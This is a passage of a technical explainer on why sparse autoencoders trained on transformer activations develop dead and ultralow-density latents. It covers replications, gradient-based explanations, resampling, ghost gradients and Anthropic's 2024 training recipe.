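The GitHub user shehper published another replication, *sparse-dictionary-learning*, with dimensions closer to Anthropic's. It uses a newly trained one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and an SAE with 4,096 latents. shehper trained the SAE on about 4 billion activation vectors and reset dead latents four times using Anthropic's scheme. In the finished SAE, 93% of latents were alive, and 5% of those were ultralow-density. The roughly 290 dead latents and 190 ultralow-density ones together make up nearly 12% of the SAE, compared with 11% in A/1.

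| | A/1 | Nanda | shehper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| SAE latents | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 2 billion | about 4 billion |
| Dead latents | 4% | none | 7% |
| Ultralow-density latents | 7% | about 60% | about 5% |
| Ultralow cut-off | 10⁻⁶, plus other properties | 10⁻⁴ | no density given |

The close match between the two smaller SAEs fits Nanda's guess about resampling, since both used Anthropic's scheme and he did not. But they also had fewer latents and trained for longer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of resampling.

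The definition of the 5% is also unclear. The code for shehper's feature browser labels a latent ultralow-density if it fires fewer than 60 times in the sampled text, because the browser needs 60 examples to fill the latent's page. The code has default settings for samples of both 10 million and 100,000 tokens, so the cut-off could be a firing frequency of either 6 × 10⁻⁶ or 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The L1 coefficients are also hard to compare. *reproducing results*, a set of notes on the same project, reports the best balance between sparsity and reconstruction at a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and shehper did not know why this was so much smaller than Anthropic's. The project's main description gives 10⁻³ for the final run. According to the notes, shehper recorded density histograms throughout training and afterwards listed the high-density and ultralow-density latents separately. Neither document compares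 the encoder directions of the ultralow-density latents, so this replication is evidence for a small cluster but not for the shared direction that Nanda found.

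## How training pushes useless latents towards the same direction

Nanda could not explain why thousands of latents that contribute almost nothing share an encoder direction. A commenter on his post later offered one explanation, and Anthropic offered another in February 2024. Both depend on what gradient descent does to a latent whose decoder direction does not help the reconstruction.

### The gradient on one active latent

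Suppose a latent fires on some token with activation f, and let d be its decoder direction. The vector ρ = x − r is the error that remains in the finished reconstruction, after the latent has added its own part. Increasing f moves the reconstruction along d, which changes the loss at the rate

```
g = ∂loss/∂f = λ − (2/n)(ρ·d)
```

where n is again the number of transformer neurons. Gradient descent increases f only if g is negative, which requires

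```
ρ·d > nλ/2
```

Let e again be the error that the other latents leave, so that ρ·d = e·d − f. The activation then stops growing at f = e·d − nλ/2. If e·d is below nλ/2, firing reduces the reconstruction loss by less than the L1 penalty it adds, so gradient descent lowers f until the latent no longer fires on that token.

If the loss sums the squared error instead of averaging it, the threshold is λ/2. For Nanda's SAE, with n = 2,048 and λ = 0.003, the threshold would be 3.07 with averaging and 0.0015 with summing. Nanda did not state in his post which he used, so we cannot tell from his coefficient alone how strong the penalty was compared with Anthropic's.

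Most latents fail the condition at the start of training. Bricken and colleagues began with random weights, so a new latent's decoder direction is unrelated to the errors on the tokens where it fires. The dot product ρ·d is negative about half the time, in which case gradient descent always lowers the activation. When it is positive, it is usually small, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. At the average cosine similarity of about 0.035, the error would need a length of about 29 for ρ·d to reach A/1's threshold of 1.02.

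The decoder direction can improve, however. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes it by

```
change in d = η (2/n) f ρ
```

after which the training code restores its length to 1. The step turns d towards the remaining error. If the latent fires on tokens with similar errors, the steps add up and d becomes useful. If it fires on unrelated tokens, they mostly cancel. The steps also shrink in proportion to f, while the L1 penalty contributes the same λ to g whether f is 10 or 0.01. A latent thus survives only if its decoder direction improves enough before the penalty silences its encoder.

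Bricken and colleagues' observations about training settings fit this explanation. They found that lower learning rates, given enough steps, produced more latents in the high-density cluster. They also list high learning rates and small batches among the causes of dead latents. Large or noisy steps could stop a latent from activating before its decoder direction has had time to improve.

### Why the last stage of dying is slow

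On a token where the latent fires, gradient descent changes its encoder vector w and encoder bias b_e by

```
change in w   = −η g (x − b_d)
change in b_e = −η g
```

If g is positive, these two changes lower the latent's pre-activation on the same token by ηg(‖x − b_d‖² + 1). The latent becomes less likely to fire on that token and on similar ones. But these changes occur only when the latent fires, so they become rarer as it fires less often.

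A simple model illustrates how much this slows the process. Let p be the latent's density, and suppose that each firing reduces p by a small fraction δ. The latent fires p times per token on average, so after N tokens

```
dp/dN = −δ p²,   which gives   1/p = 1/p₀ + δN
```

where p₀ is the starting density. Once δN is much larger than 1/p₀, the density is close to 1/(δN), and the starting point hardly matters. With δ = 1/800, a latent that starts at 10⁻³ and one that starts at 10⁻⁵ both end up near 10⁻⁷ after 8 billion tokens, about where the lower peak of A/16 lies. Reaching 10⁻⁸ would take another 72 billion tokens.

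This value of δ was chosen to fit A/16, and real latents would not all share it. But the model shows how dying latents could form a separate peak in a density histogram instead of spreading over all low densities. It is also consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that more of the cluster's latents died with longer training.

### The hyperplane hypothesis

The reader who plotted the encoder biases of Nanda's SAE proposed, in a comment on *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, that the ultralow-density latents were on their way to becoming dead. If a latent cannot improve the reconstruction, the loss is lowest when it does not fire at all. Training should therefore move its encoder vector towards a solution of

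```
minimise over w:   average of ReLU(w·x + b)
```

where x is the encoder's input and b the latent's bias. The equation w·x + b = 0 describes a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the activation space in two. The latent fires only for activations on one side of it. The average is lowest when nearly all the data lie on the other side. If the best hyperplane depends little on b, the reader argued, all dying latents should converge on the same encoder direction.

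This would also explain why Nanda could not interpret the direction. Training would have selected it because latents pointing that way fire on almost no tokens, and the few tokens they do fire on need not have anything in common. The direction also would not have to match one of the main directions in which the activations vary, because those depend on the overall spread of the data, whereas the average above depends only on the data beyond the hyperplane.

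However, there is no reason to expect the decoder directions to be similar. The reader pointed out that the L1 penalty dominates the gradient for a useless latent's encoder, while the gradient for its decoder depends on the reconstruction error.

As evidence, the reader cited the cluster's large negative biases in Anthropic's plot and the spread of its encoder-decoder dot products around zero. The biases in Nanda's SAE were not unusually negative, even though the shared direction had appeared there. This weakens the reader's case but doesn't refute it, because a hyperplane's orientation can also separate the data.

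A more basic problem is that the minimisation has many solutions. A latent with an encoder vector of zero never fires if its bias is negative, and a latent with any other encoder vector never fires if its bias is negative enough. To account for the shared direction, the hypothesis would need to explain why training leads thousands of latents to the same solution.

Nanda found the comment persuasive but noted that once a latent is off on a token, lowering its pre-activation further, for example from −4 to −5, has no benefit. He suggested comparing the shared direction with the average gradient over the data, perhaps weighted by how often a small change would turn a latent off.

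The reader also predicted that density would fall steadily throughout training and never stabilize, because firing on one token in a million helps the reconstruction no more than firing on one in ten million. To test this, the reader suggested exempting a random subset of rare latents from Nanda's resets and tracking their densities. Nanda's post does not include such a run, but he had already seen density rise late in training, which is evidence against the prediction.

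Removing all of the latents had reduced the recovered performance of Nanda's SAE by only about one percentage point. The reader left open the possibility that the latents were useful together in a way that no single latent revealed, but this result means any joint contribution must have been small.

### A second negative bias

In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic published a more specific explanation, saying they believed they had identified the shared direction. The latents in the cluster put almost all of their encoder weight on a few transformer neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Almost every other latent has similar weights on these neurons, but the high-density latents also have large weights on other neurons.

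Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. In their account, each time one fired, the gradient lowered its activation and moved its weights on the more active neurons towards zero. This explains why only the weights on the weakly active neurons are left, but not why those weights point in the same direction in thousands of latents. They used the pre-encoder bias to explain the shared direction.

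"Towards Monosemanticity" defines the pre-encoder bias in two ways. In the main text, it is b_d, which the SAE subtracts from its input. In the appendix, it is −b_d, which the SAE adds. According to the February explanation, the weights have the opposite sign to the pre-encoder bias, which is correct only with the appendix's definition. The weights therefore have the same sign as the matching entries of b_d.

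To see why, let S be the set of weakly active neurons, so that x_j is close to zero for each neuron j in S, and let b_j be the entry of b_d for neuron j. The latent's pre-activation is then approximately

```
z ≈ Σ w_j (x_j − b_j)  −  Σ w_j b_j  +  b_e
    (j not in S)          (j in S)
```

The second sum is nearly the same on every token, so it works like an additional bias. If each w_j in S has the same sign as b_j, this bias is negative and makes the latent less likely to fire.

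Gradient descent produces exactly these signs. The encoder's input from a neuron in S is about −b_j, so the change in the neuron's weight is

```
change in w_j = −η g (0 − b_j) = η g b_j
```

When g is positive, every firing moves w_j in the direction of b_j's sign, whichever token caused it. For the other neurons, x_j − b_j can have either sign. A latent with a large positive weight on such a neuron tends to fire when x_j − b_j is positive, and the resulting step lowers the weight. If the weight is negative, the step tends to raise it. These weights therefore drift towards zero, while the weights in S keep moving in the same direction in every useless latent.

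An example with three neurons shows both effects. Let b_d = (0.1, 0.1, 1), and let the first two neurons be silent on nearly every token. On the token x = (0, 0, 3), the encoder's input is x − b_d = (−0.1, −0.1, 2). Suppose the latent's encoder vector is (0, 0, 0.5), its encoder bias is 0, and ηg is 0.1 at each step.

| | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Pre-activation on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 1.0 |
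| After one step | (0.01, 0.01, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.498 |
| After two steps | (0.02, 0.02, 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.004 |

After two steps, the latent no longer fires on this token. Its weight on the third neuron has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, while its weights on the silent neurons have risen from 0 to 0.02. On every token where the first two neurons are silent, those weights now contribute 2 × 0.02 × (−0.1) = −0.004 to the pre-activation.

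But the encoder bias contributes −0.2, fifty times as much. With plain gradient descent, each step lowers the encoder bias by ηg and the second bias by ηg times the sum of b_j² over S. If every b_j in S is 0.1, S needs 100 weakly active neurons for the second bias to fall as fast as the encoder bias. So the mechanism has the right sign but could be weak.

The optimiser may strengthen it. Bricken and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. Templeton, Batson and Henighan did not discuss its role, so what follows is an inference from Adam's formula, not a published finding. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

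```
−η m / (√v + ε)
```

where ε is a very small constant. If a weight's gradient is about the same each time, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero while √v is not, so the steps are small. The weights on weakly active neurons have small but consistent gradients, and Adam would move them about as fast as it moves the encoder bias.

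In the example, a first Adam step of size 0.1 would change the encoder vector to (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and the encoder bias to −0.1. The two silent neurons would then contribute −0.02, ten times as much as after one step of plain gradient descent. Ten such neurons would contribute as much as the encoder bias, compared with 100 under plain gradient descent.

This advantage shrinks when a latent is nearly dead. Suppose a latent in A/1 fires on one token in a batch of 8,192 and only the L1 penalty contributes to its gradient. For a weight with an input of 0.1, the gradient averaged over the batch is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the latent had not fired for a long time before that, Adam's usual settings give a √v of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. This is below the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so ε limits the step. The shared direction would therefore have to develop mostly while the latents still fired fairly often. Bricken and colleagues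 name the optimiser as one of the factors that affect the number of dead latents, but they do not compare optimisers.

### How strong the evidence for the second bias is

Templeton, Batson and Henighan called their explanation "a potential account" at the start of their note, but towards the end they wrote that they had identified the cause. They reported that experiments on larger models had confirmed some of its implications, but did not give figures or say which implications they had tested. They also gave no figures for the concentration of encoder weight on weakly active neurons. Anthropic published the note in a collection of preliminary results and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

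Later work supports one part of the mechanism, that a constant part of the input can silence latents whatever the token. Simon and colleagues traced the latents that start out silent on every token to a constant term w·μ in the pre-activation, where μ is the average activation vector. For SAEs with random starting weights and biases of zero, they derived the share of latents that ReLU silences on every token in a sample:

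```
share silent = Φ(−C/γ)
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. The formula predicts that one latent in 100,000 will be silent when γ = 1, and about 39% when γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of AlphaFold3. These predictions closely matched the results on synthetic activations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, those with higher γ tended to have more silent latents, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

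In this work, however, the latents were silent because of their random starting weights, whereas the February account concerns weights that training has aligned. Bricken and colleagues started b_d at the geometric median of the data, which should remove most of the constant offset before training, so their ultralow-density latents probably fired at first and declined later. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* reports that a larger offset in the input leaves fewer units alive at the end of training, in SAEs as well as in image classifiers and game-playing agents. Neither paper examined whether the silenced latents had come to share an encoder direction.

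### Both explanations and Nanda's observations

The two explanations are compatible. An encoder vector with weights only on the neurons in S, each with the same sign as b_j, has a negative dot product with nearly every centred activation, so almost all the data lies on the side of its hyperplane where the latent is inactive. The February account identifies a particular hyperplane and describes how gradient descent could lead there, which the forum comment had left open.

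| Observation | Hyperplane hypothesis | February 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder direction | Plausible | Explained |
| Same direction with a second seed | Plausible | Explained |
| Scattered decoder directions | Explained | Explained |
| 95% of the cluster firing on one token | Explained by the shared direction | Explained by the shared direction |
| No unusually negative biases in Nanda's cluster | Plausible | Plausible |
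| New cluster after orthogonalisation | Plausible | Plausible only under extra assumptions |
| Late rise in density | Contradicts the prediction | Not explained |

In the February account, seeds agree because b_d and the set of weakly active neurons depend mainly on the transformer and the data, so two SAEs trained on the same transformer should develop nearly the same second bias. The hyperplane hypothesis can explain the agreement only if one hyperplane is clearly better than the others or easier for training to reach.

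How well the February account applies to Nanda's SAE also depends on whether he used a pre-encoder bias, which his post does not mention. Without one, a silent neuron in a ReLU transformer would give the SAE's encoder an input of exactly zero, and the second bias would disappear. Nanda's transformer used GELU, however, which outputs values between about −0.17 and zero for negative inputs. A mostly inactive GELU neuron therefore gives the encoder a small negative input even without a pre-encoder bias, and a positive weight on that input would still act as a negative bias. The explanation could work with or without a pre-encoder bias, though the exact direction would differ.

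Some of Nanda's failed attempts to interpret the direction are weak evidence against the February account. He found that the direction was spread over many neurons, while Templeton, Batson and Henighan described a small number. Both descriptions could fit a direction that uses 100 of his transformer's 2,048 neurons, which is a small share but far too many for a latent that depends on only one or two. He also found no connection with the average activation, but a direction that training derives from b_d can be quite unlike b_d. In the three-neuron example, the direction (1, 1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with b_d, because the third neuron dominates b_d.

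A more direct test would check whether Nanda's shared direction has its largest weights on the least active neurons of gelu-1l. Both the transformer and the SAE are public. Templeton, Batson and Henighan did not say whether they examined his SAE or only their own.

The scattered decoder directions fit both explanations, because a latent that dies early keeps a decoder direction close to its random starting value. On the token that activated 95% of Nanda's cluster, gradient descent would have turned all of those latents' decoder directions towards the same error. But such tokens are rare and each has only a small effect, so the directions could still look random at the end of training.

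The shared encoder direction explains the mass firing, whatever caused the latents to share it. If the February account is right, many normally quiet neurons should also have been unusually active on the token. This is testable, but Nanda did not report which neurons were active on it.

The second bias could also explain why the encoder biases in Nanda's cluster were not unusually negative. His transformer had four times as many neurons as Anthropic's, so it may have had more weakly active ones. The combined effect of these neurons could have kept the latents from activating without a strongly negative encoder bias. There is no published count of weakly active neurons in the two transformers to support this.

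Nanda's orthogonalisation experiment is harder for the February account. Suppose that the shared direction u is exactly proportional to the entries of b_d for the neurons in S. If the encoder vector w has weights only on those neurons and is orthogonal to u, then

```
Σ w_j b_j = 0
(j in S)
```

and the second bias vanishes. In this simplest form, the account predicts that Nanda's constraint should have removed the mechanism, yet a new cluster with its own shared direction appeared.

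The explanation can still hold if u is not exactly proportional to those entries. Adam tends to move all the weights in S by similar amounts, so u may reflect the signs of the entries more than their sizes. If b_d has the entries 0.1 and 0.3 for two silent neurons and u is (1, 1)/√2, the orthogonal direction (−1, 1)/√2 still provides a constant input of −0.14, half the input along u. Training could then use this direction as a weaker second bias. Other neurons with nearly constant activations could have the same effect.

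The forum comment gave a simpler explanation for the new cluster, which was that several hyperplanes might each have almost all the data on one side. But Nanda had already published the result, so the comment did not predict it. The explanation also requires one hyperplane to be favoured strongly enough for two seeds to agree on it, and another to be good enough to replace it when the first is forbidden. Nobody had shown that both conditions hold.

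Neither explanation accounts for the late rise in density. Nanda's resets can help explain why his cluster had a higher density than Anthropic's, because the latents had less time to die. In the simple model with δ = 1/800, a newly reset latent would fall to a density of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ over the 120 million tokens between two resets. But density can only fall in that model, and in Nanda's run it rose past 10⁻⁵ towards 10⁻⁴.

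Because the latents share the direction u, a small movement of b_d against u would make the whole cluster fire more often. If b_d changes by a vector Δ, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder vector s u changes by −s u·Δ. It is unknown why b_d would move against u late in training.

Nanda's bug with the decoder lengths might also have contributed. If a decoder vector has length c instead of 1, the condition for increasing the latent's activation becomes ρ·d > nλ/(2c), where d is still the unit vector along it. As c grows, the threshold falls, and some latents might begin to reduce the reconstruction loss by more than they add in L1 penalty. However, after training, the cluster added very little to the reconstruction, and Nanda did not report its decoder lengths separately.

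Results with another penalty are a further reason to be cautious about predicting densities from gradients alone. In the same February 2024 collection from Anthropic, Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Bricken described SAEs with a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. This penalty pushes barely active latents towards zero as strongly as the L1 penalty does but has almost no effect on strongly active ones. These SAEs had many more high-density latents, some of which fired on over 10% of tokens. If density depended only on the total downward gradient that a latent accumulates, a strong enough tanh penalty should have eliminated these latents. It did not, and the researchers had no solid theory of why.

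## Why resampling and ghost gradients did not settle the problem

If a latent declines because its decoder direction never becomes useful, an obvious repair is to give it a new direction. Anthropic published two methods that do this. Resampling, from October 2023, resets latents that have not fired for about 100 million tokens. Most ultralow-density latents fire several times in that span, so it misses them. Ghost gradients, from January 2024, act after only 2 million tokens without firing and so reach far more of the cluster, but they brought little benefit on larger models.

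### The 2023 resampling procedure

Bricken and colleagues trained each SAE for 1 million steps and looked for dead latents only four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. Each check then went as follows:

1. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors.
2. For each dead latent, draw one of these vectors with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
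3. Scale the vector to length 1 and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
4. Point the encoder vector the same way, with 0.2 times the average length for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
5. Clear the running averages that Adam keeps for the changed weights.

Because resampling weights each vector by its squared loss, a vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to seed a new latent. Seeding gives the latent a better start than random weights would. In A/1, firing along a typical random direction lowers the loss only if the SAE's error has a norm of about 29. If the seed vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the SAE's error on it, a norm of about 2 is enough.

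The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. The loss still jumped after each reset, and resetting too often made training diverge. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* recommends lowering the learning rate after each resampling, then raising it again, and ranks this third in importance, behind the SAE's width and resampling itself.

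Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the loss and produced more high-density latents. It also did better than resetting dead latents to random weights. But they called their evidence anecdotal and did not publish rigorous tests of each training choice.

### What the silent window misses

With 8,192 tokens per step, the window of 12,500 steps covers 102.4 million tokens. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷, where the lower peak of A/16 lies, fires about ten times in such a window. By the silence formula, the chance that it never fires is

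```
e^(−10.24) ≈ 0.00004
```

so each check would reset about 4 in every 100,000 of these latents. At a density of 10⁻⁸ the chance is 36%, and a latent that kept this density throughout would have an 83% chance of failing at least one of the four checks. The density has to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁹ before a single check is more likely to reset a latent than to pass it.

Another weakness is that resampling stopped after step 100,000, although training continued for another 900,000 steps, or 7.4 billion tokens. A latent that stopped activating during that time stayed in the SAE as wasted capacity.

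The two weaknesses combine in the simple model of dying latents with δ = 1/800. At the last check, a declining latent has a density of about 10⁻⁶ and has fired about 107 times in the window. It fired more often in the earlier windows, so it passes all four checks. Its density then falls to 10⁻⁷ by the end of training. In this model, a cluster could form at A/16's lower peak without any of its latents qualifying for a reset.

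Bricken and colleagues called such latents de facto dead. If the checks stay at the same early steps, a longer run produces more of them but no further chances to replace them.

A shorter window would catch more of the cluster, but it would also catch latents for rare but real features. The algorithm in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still resets only latents that never fire during the counting period. It improves on the 2023 seeding by pointing the new decoder direction along the SAE's error instead of along the input.

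### Resetting everything below a threshold

Nanda's rule reset every latent with a density below 10⁻⁵, even if it still fired occasionally. Over the 120 million tokens between resets, a latent at that threshold fires about 1,200 times, give or take 35, so its density can be measured accurately enough to apply the rule. Every latent in a cluster like A/16's would fall below the threshold and be reset.

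A fixed threshold would also remove many useful latents, since the upper peak of A/16 is around 10⁻⁵. Because wider SAEs pick up rarer features, the threshold removes more useful latents as the SAE grows. Nanda accepted this loss because his rarest latents seemed uninterpretable, but the rule also missed his cluster once it drifted above the threshold.

A measure of what each latent contributes would be a better basis for resetting than density. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, describes one candidate. The team let decoder vectors be shorter than 1 and added a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights. The L1 penalty favors long decoder vectors for useful latents, because a longer vector makes the same contribution with a smaller activation. The lengths split into a group near 1 and a shorter group, which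 roughly matched how much the reconstruction worsened when the team removed individual latents. The match was imperfect, and the looser constraint did not improve the SAEs. In the same month, Anthropic mentioned that resampling "low value" latents might lower the loss.

### How ghost gradients work

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton introduced ghost gradients in Anthropic's January 2024 update. They reported that the share of dead latents grew with the size of the SAE and could easily exceed 50% in very large ones, even with resampling. Their method does not reset any weights. It adds a term to the loss at every step, so that dead latents receive a gradient again:

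1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error ρ = x − r.
2. Take the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens and compute their activations again, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Multiply their decoder directions by these activations, add them up, and scale the sum g to half the length of ρ.
4. Compute the squared error between g and ρ, scale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

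In symbols, with d_i for the decoder direction of latent i and z_i for its pre-activation,

```
g = γ Σ exp(z_i) d_i,   with γ chosen so that ‖g‖ = ½‖ρ‖
    (i dead)

ghost loss = c ‖ρ − g‖²
```

Training treats γ and c as constants when it computes gradients. At a pre-activation of −4, ReLU has a slope of zero but exp has a slope of about 0.018, so the exponential lets the encoder weights change. The ghost loss also turns the dead latents' decoder directions towards the part of the activation that the SAE has failed to reconstruct. If the February 2024 account of the cluster is right, its latents lacked this.

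*A note on ghost grads* warns that some implementations mistakenly add the decoder bias b_d to g. The reconstruction r already contains b_d, so the error ρ already has b_d subtracted. Adding it to g would make the dead latents use part of their capacity to cancel a constant vector.

Jermyn and Templeton scaled g to half the length of ρ so that the gradient would tend to raise the pre-activations. The formula shows when it does. Raising them all by the same small amount makes g longer without turning it, which lowers the ghost loss only if

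```
g·ρ > ‖g‖²,   or equivalently   cos(g, ρ) > ½
```

The dead latents' combined output therefore has to lie within 60 degrees of the error. With random decoder directions like those in Nanda's cluster, the angle would usually start close to 90 degrees. The ghost loss would first have to turn the decoder directions, although it could immediately raise individual latents that happen to point toward the error.

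### Which latents the trigger reaches

A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ has an 82% chance, at any given moment, of having been silent for the last 2 million tokens, so ghost gradients would act on it most of the time. Gao and colleagues later used a similar loss, AuxK, which typically treats a latent as dead after it has been silent for 10 million tokens. The table gives the chance that each method would treat a latent as dead when it checks.

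| Density | Resampling (102.4 million tokens) | AuxK (10 million) | Ghost gradients (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 36% | 90% | 98% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.004% | 37% | 82% |
| 10⁻⁶ | almost 0 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 10⁻⁵ | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

None of the three methods would have acted on Nanda's cluster by the end of his run, because most of its latents fired at least once in 30,000 tokens, or about 67 times in 2 million. The ghost trigger also does not distinguish useless latents from those for rare features. A latent for a real feature with a density of 10⁻⁶ would receive ghost gradients 14% of the time. This is milder than a reset, because the latent keeps its existing weights as a starting point.

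Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, and often none. With the same number of live latents, these SAEs performed at least as well as those trained with resampling. Neither result shows that the ultralow-density cluster had disappeared. A latent that fires once in 1.5 million tokens usually counts as alive when checked over a few million tokens, yet its density is below the 10⁻⁶ cut-off that Bricken and colleagues used for the cluster in A/1. Settling the question would require density histograms of SAEs trained with ghost gradients and interpretability scores for the revived latents.

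### The bug and Google DeepMind's replication

In February 2024, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every latent as dead for an initial period of training, so ghost gradients acted on all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also wrote that ghost gradients had helped a lot with one-layer transformers but had made little difference in initial experiments with larger ones. The team did not understand well when or why the method helped.

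Google DeepMind found a likely reason for the bug's benefit. Step 3 fixes the length of g however many latents contribute to it. If M dead latents contribute equally and in the same direction, each supplies 1/M of g, and the gradient each receives shrinks in the same proportion. A single dead latent would then get a gradient a thousand times as large as it would if 999 others were also dead. There is no obvious reason why reviving a latent should require a larger gradient when fewer others are dead.

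The team's remedy was to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. In an SAE with m latents, the gradient per dead latent is then proportional to

```
(1/M) × (M/m) = 1/m
```

which no longer depends on M. To test the connection with Anthropic's bug, DeepMind deliberately treated all latents as dead for the first K steps. With the original ghost loss, results improved steadily as K rose from 0 to 100,000 steps, or about 410 million tokens. With the rescaled loss, K made little difference. This fits the explanation that the bug had helped by spreading an excessive gradient over more latents.

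DeepMind compared methods by how much of the transformer's performance an SAE preserved at a given L0, the average number of latents active per token. The original ghost gradients were better than no repair but typically worse than resampling. Rescaling them removed most of this disadvantage, and for L0 between 20 and 100 the two methods performed about equally well. The comparison covered transformers from the one-layer gelu-1l to Pythia 2.8B, and three kinds of activations. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations, the kind that Bricken and colleagues and Nanda had used, and ghost gradients did relatively better on MLP outputs. DeepMind could not explain this difference and suspected that its training settings might be responsible.

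Some of DeepMind's training runs with ghost gradients also diverged. The team traced this to latents that the code had marked as dead but that occasionally fired with high activations. The exponential in ghost gradients turns a pre-activation of 10 into about 22,000. DeepMind did not mention the ultralow-density cluster, but the cluster's latents are obvious candidates, since they go long enough without firing to count as dead but still fire occasionally. Replacing exp(z) with exp(min(z, 0)), which never exceeds 1, stopped the divergence.

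The extra computation that ghost gradients required was a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Anthropic estimated that they roughly doubled the computation for an SAE, but Google DeepMind measured 50% more time per update and at most about 25% more total training time. DeepMind still kept resampling as its default because it saw no compelling reason to switch.

### Later versions of the ghost loss

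Other researchers simplified the idea. AuxK uses only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and multiplies the extra loss by a small fixed coefficient, typically 1/32. Gao and colleagues estimate that this adds about 10% to the computation. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a similar loss. It kept the number of dead latents from rising sharply during training and improved the SAEs' scores on the paper's test of whether latents separate the different meanings of a word.

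A loss of this kind does not always prevent latents from firing extremely rarely. In *SynthSAEBench*, two SAE designs trained with an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents still had more dead latents when L0 was as low as 15. These latents fired far less than once per window. The paper suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, where no small change to the weights would improve them. A modified auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents in one of the designs.

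In March 2024, Anthropic reported that other changes to its training had made several earlier improvements unnecessary. The recipe it published in April no longer used resampling or ghost gradients, and it left fewer than 1% of latents dead.

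## The training changes of 2024 and the disappearance of the peak

Resampling and ghost gradients act on latents that have already stopped activating, whereas Anthropic's April 2024 recipe changes how an SAE trains from the first step. In June, a density histogram by Gao and colleagues had only one peak. It is still uncertain which change removed the ultralow-density peak, because researchers changed many things at once and judged most of them by training loss alone.

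### The February list and the March withdrawal

In February 2024, Anthropic published a list of improvements to SAE training alongside its explanation of the cluster. One was to set Adam's β₁ parameter to zero. β₁ controls how much of the running average m carries over from one step to the next, so with β₁ = 0 Adam follows only the current gradient. The list also included letting decoder vectors be shorter than 1, dropping the pre-encoder bias, and removing latents from the SAE (pruning).

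Adam's formula suggests how β₁ = 0 might save some latents. Suppose the L1 penalty has been lowering a latent's encoder bias by η at every step until the latent stops firing. Its gradient is now zero, but m still contains the earlier gradients, so Adam keeps lowering the bias by a further total of about

```
η (β₁ + β₁² + β₁³ + …) = η β₁ / (1 − β₁)
```

That movement equals 9 extra steps at β₁ = 0.9 and 99 at β₁ = 0.99. A latent that has just stopped firing therefore ends up well below its threshold, where small shifts in the shared bias are less likely to revive it. With β₁ = 0, it stays close to the threshold.

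Google DeepMind tested two of the February changes besides the shorter decoder vectors. Setting β₁ to zero usually improved the trade-off between sparsity and preserved performance, and never made it worse. Dropping the pre-encoder bias made results slightly worse at β₁ = 0.99 and made little difference at β₁ = 0. The team adopted only the β₁ change. Because the team measured performance, these results don't show how either change affected latents that rarely fire.

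In March, Anthropic withdrew several of its recommendations, including β₁ = 0, pruning and ghost gradients. They had helped with its earlier training process, but they no longer gave a meaningful improvement after other changes, including bug fixes, had lowered the loss. Bugs may therefore have caused some of the latent deaths that Anthropic had been trying to address, though it did not say which bugs it had fixed or what they had affected.

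### The April 2024 recipe

The recipe that Anthropic published in April changes both the encoder and the loss:

```
f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
r = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − r‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖
```

The encoder no longer subtracts b_d, and the decoder vectors d_i can have any length. The squared error is now a sum over the n entries of the activation vector instead of an average. Anthropic also multiplies all the activations by one constant so that their average length is √n, which gives the same λ roughly the same effect for transformers of different sizes. A typical run has λ = 5 and lasts 200,000 steps, with 2,048 or 4,096 activation vectors per step. β₁ is back at 0.9.

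Anthropic was trying to lower the loss and had not tested every choice separately, so explanations of how each change might keep latents from dying are mostly inferences. Gao and colleagues did, however, test the choice of starting weights.

### Decoder vectors of any length

Anthropic considered the new penalty, which multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, the most important change since 2023. It does not make it easier for a latent to earn its place. If ℓ is the length of the decoder vector and u the unit vector along it, a latent still lowers the loss only if the error left by the others extends more than λ/2 along u. What changes is how a useless latent declines. With ρ again standing for the remaining error, the gradients are

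```
∂loss/∂f = ℓ (λ − 2 ρ·u)
∂loss/∂ℓ = f (λ − 2 ρ·u)
```

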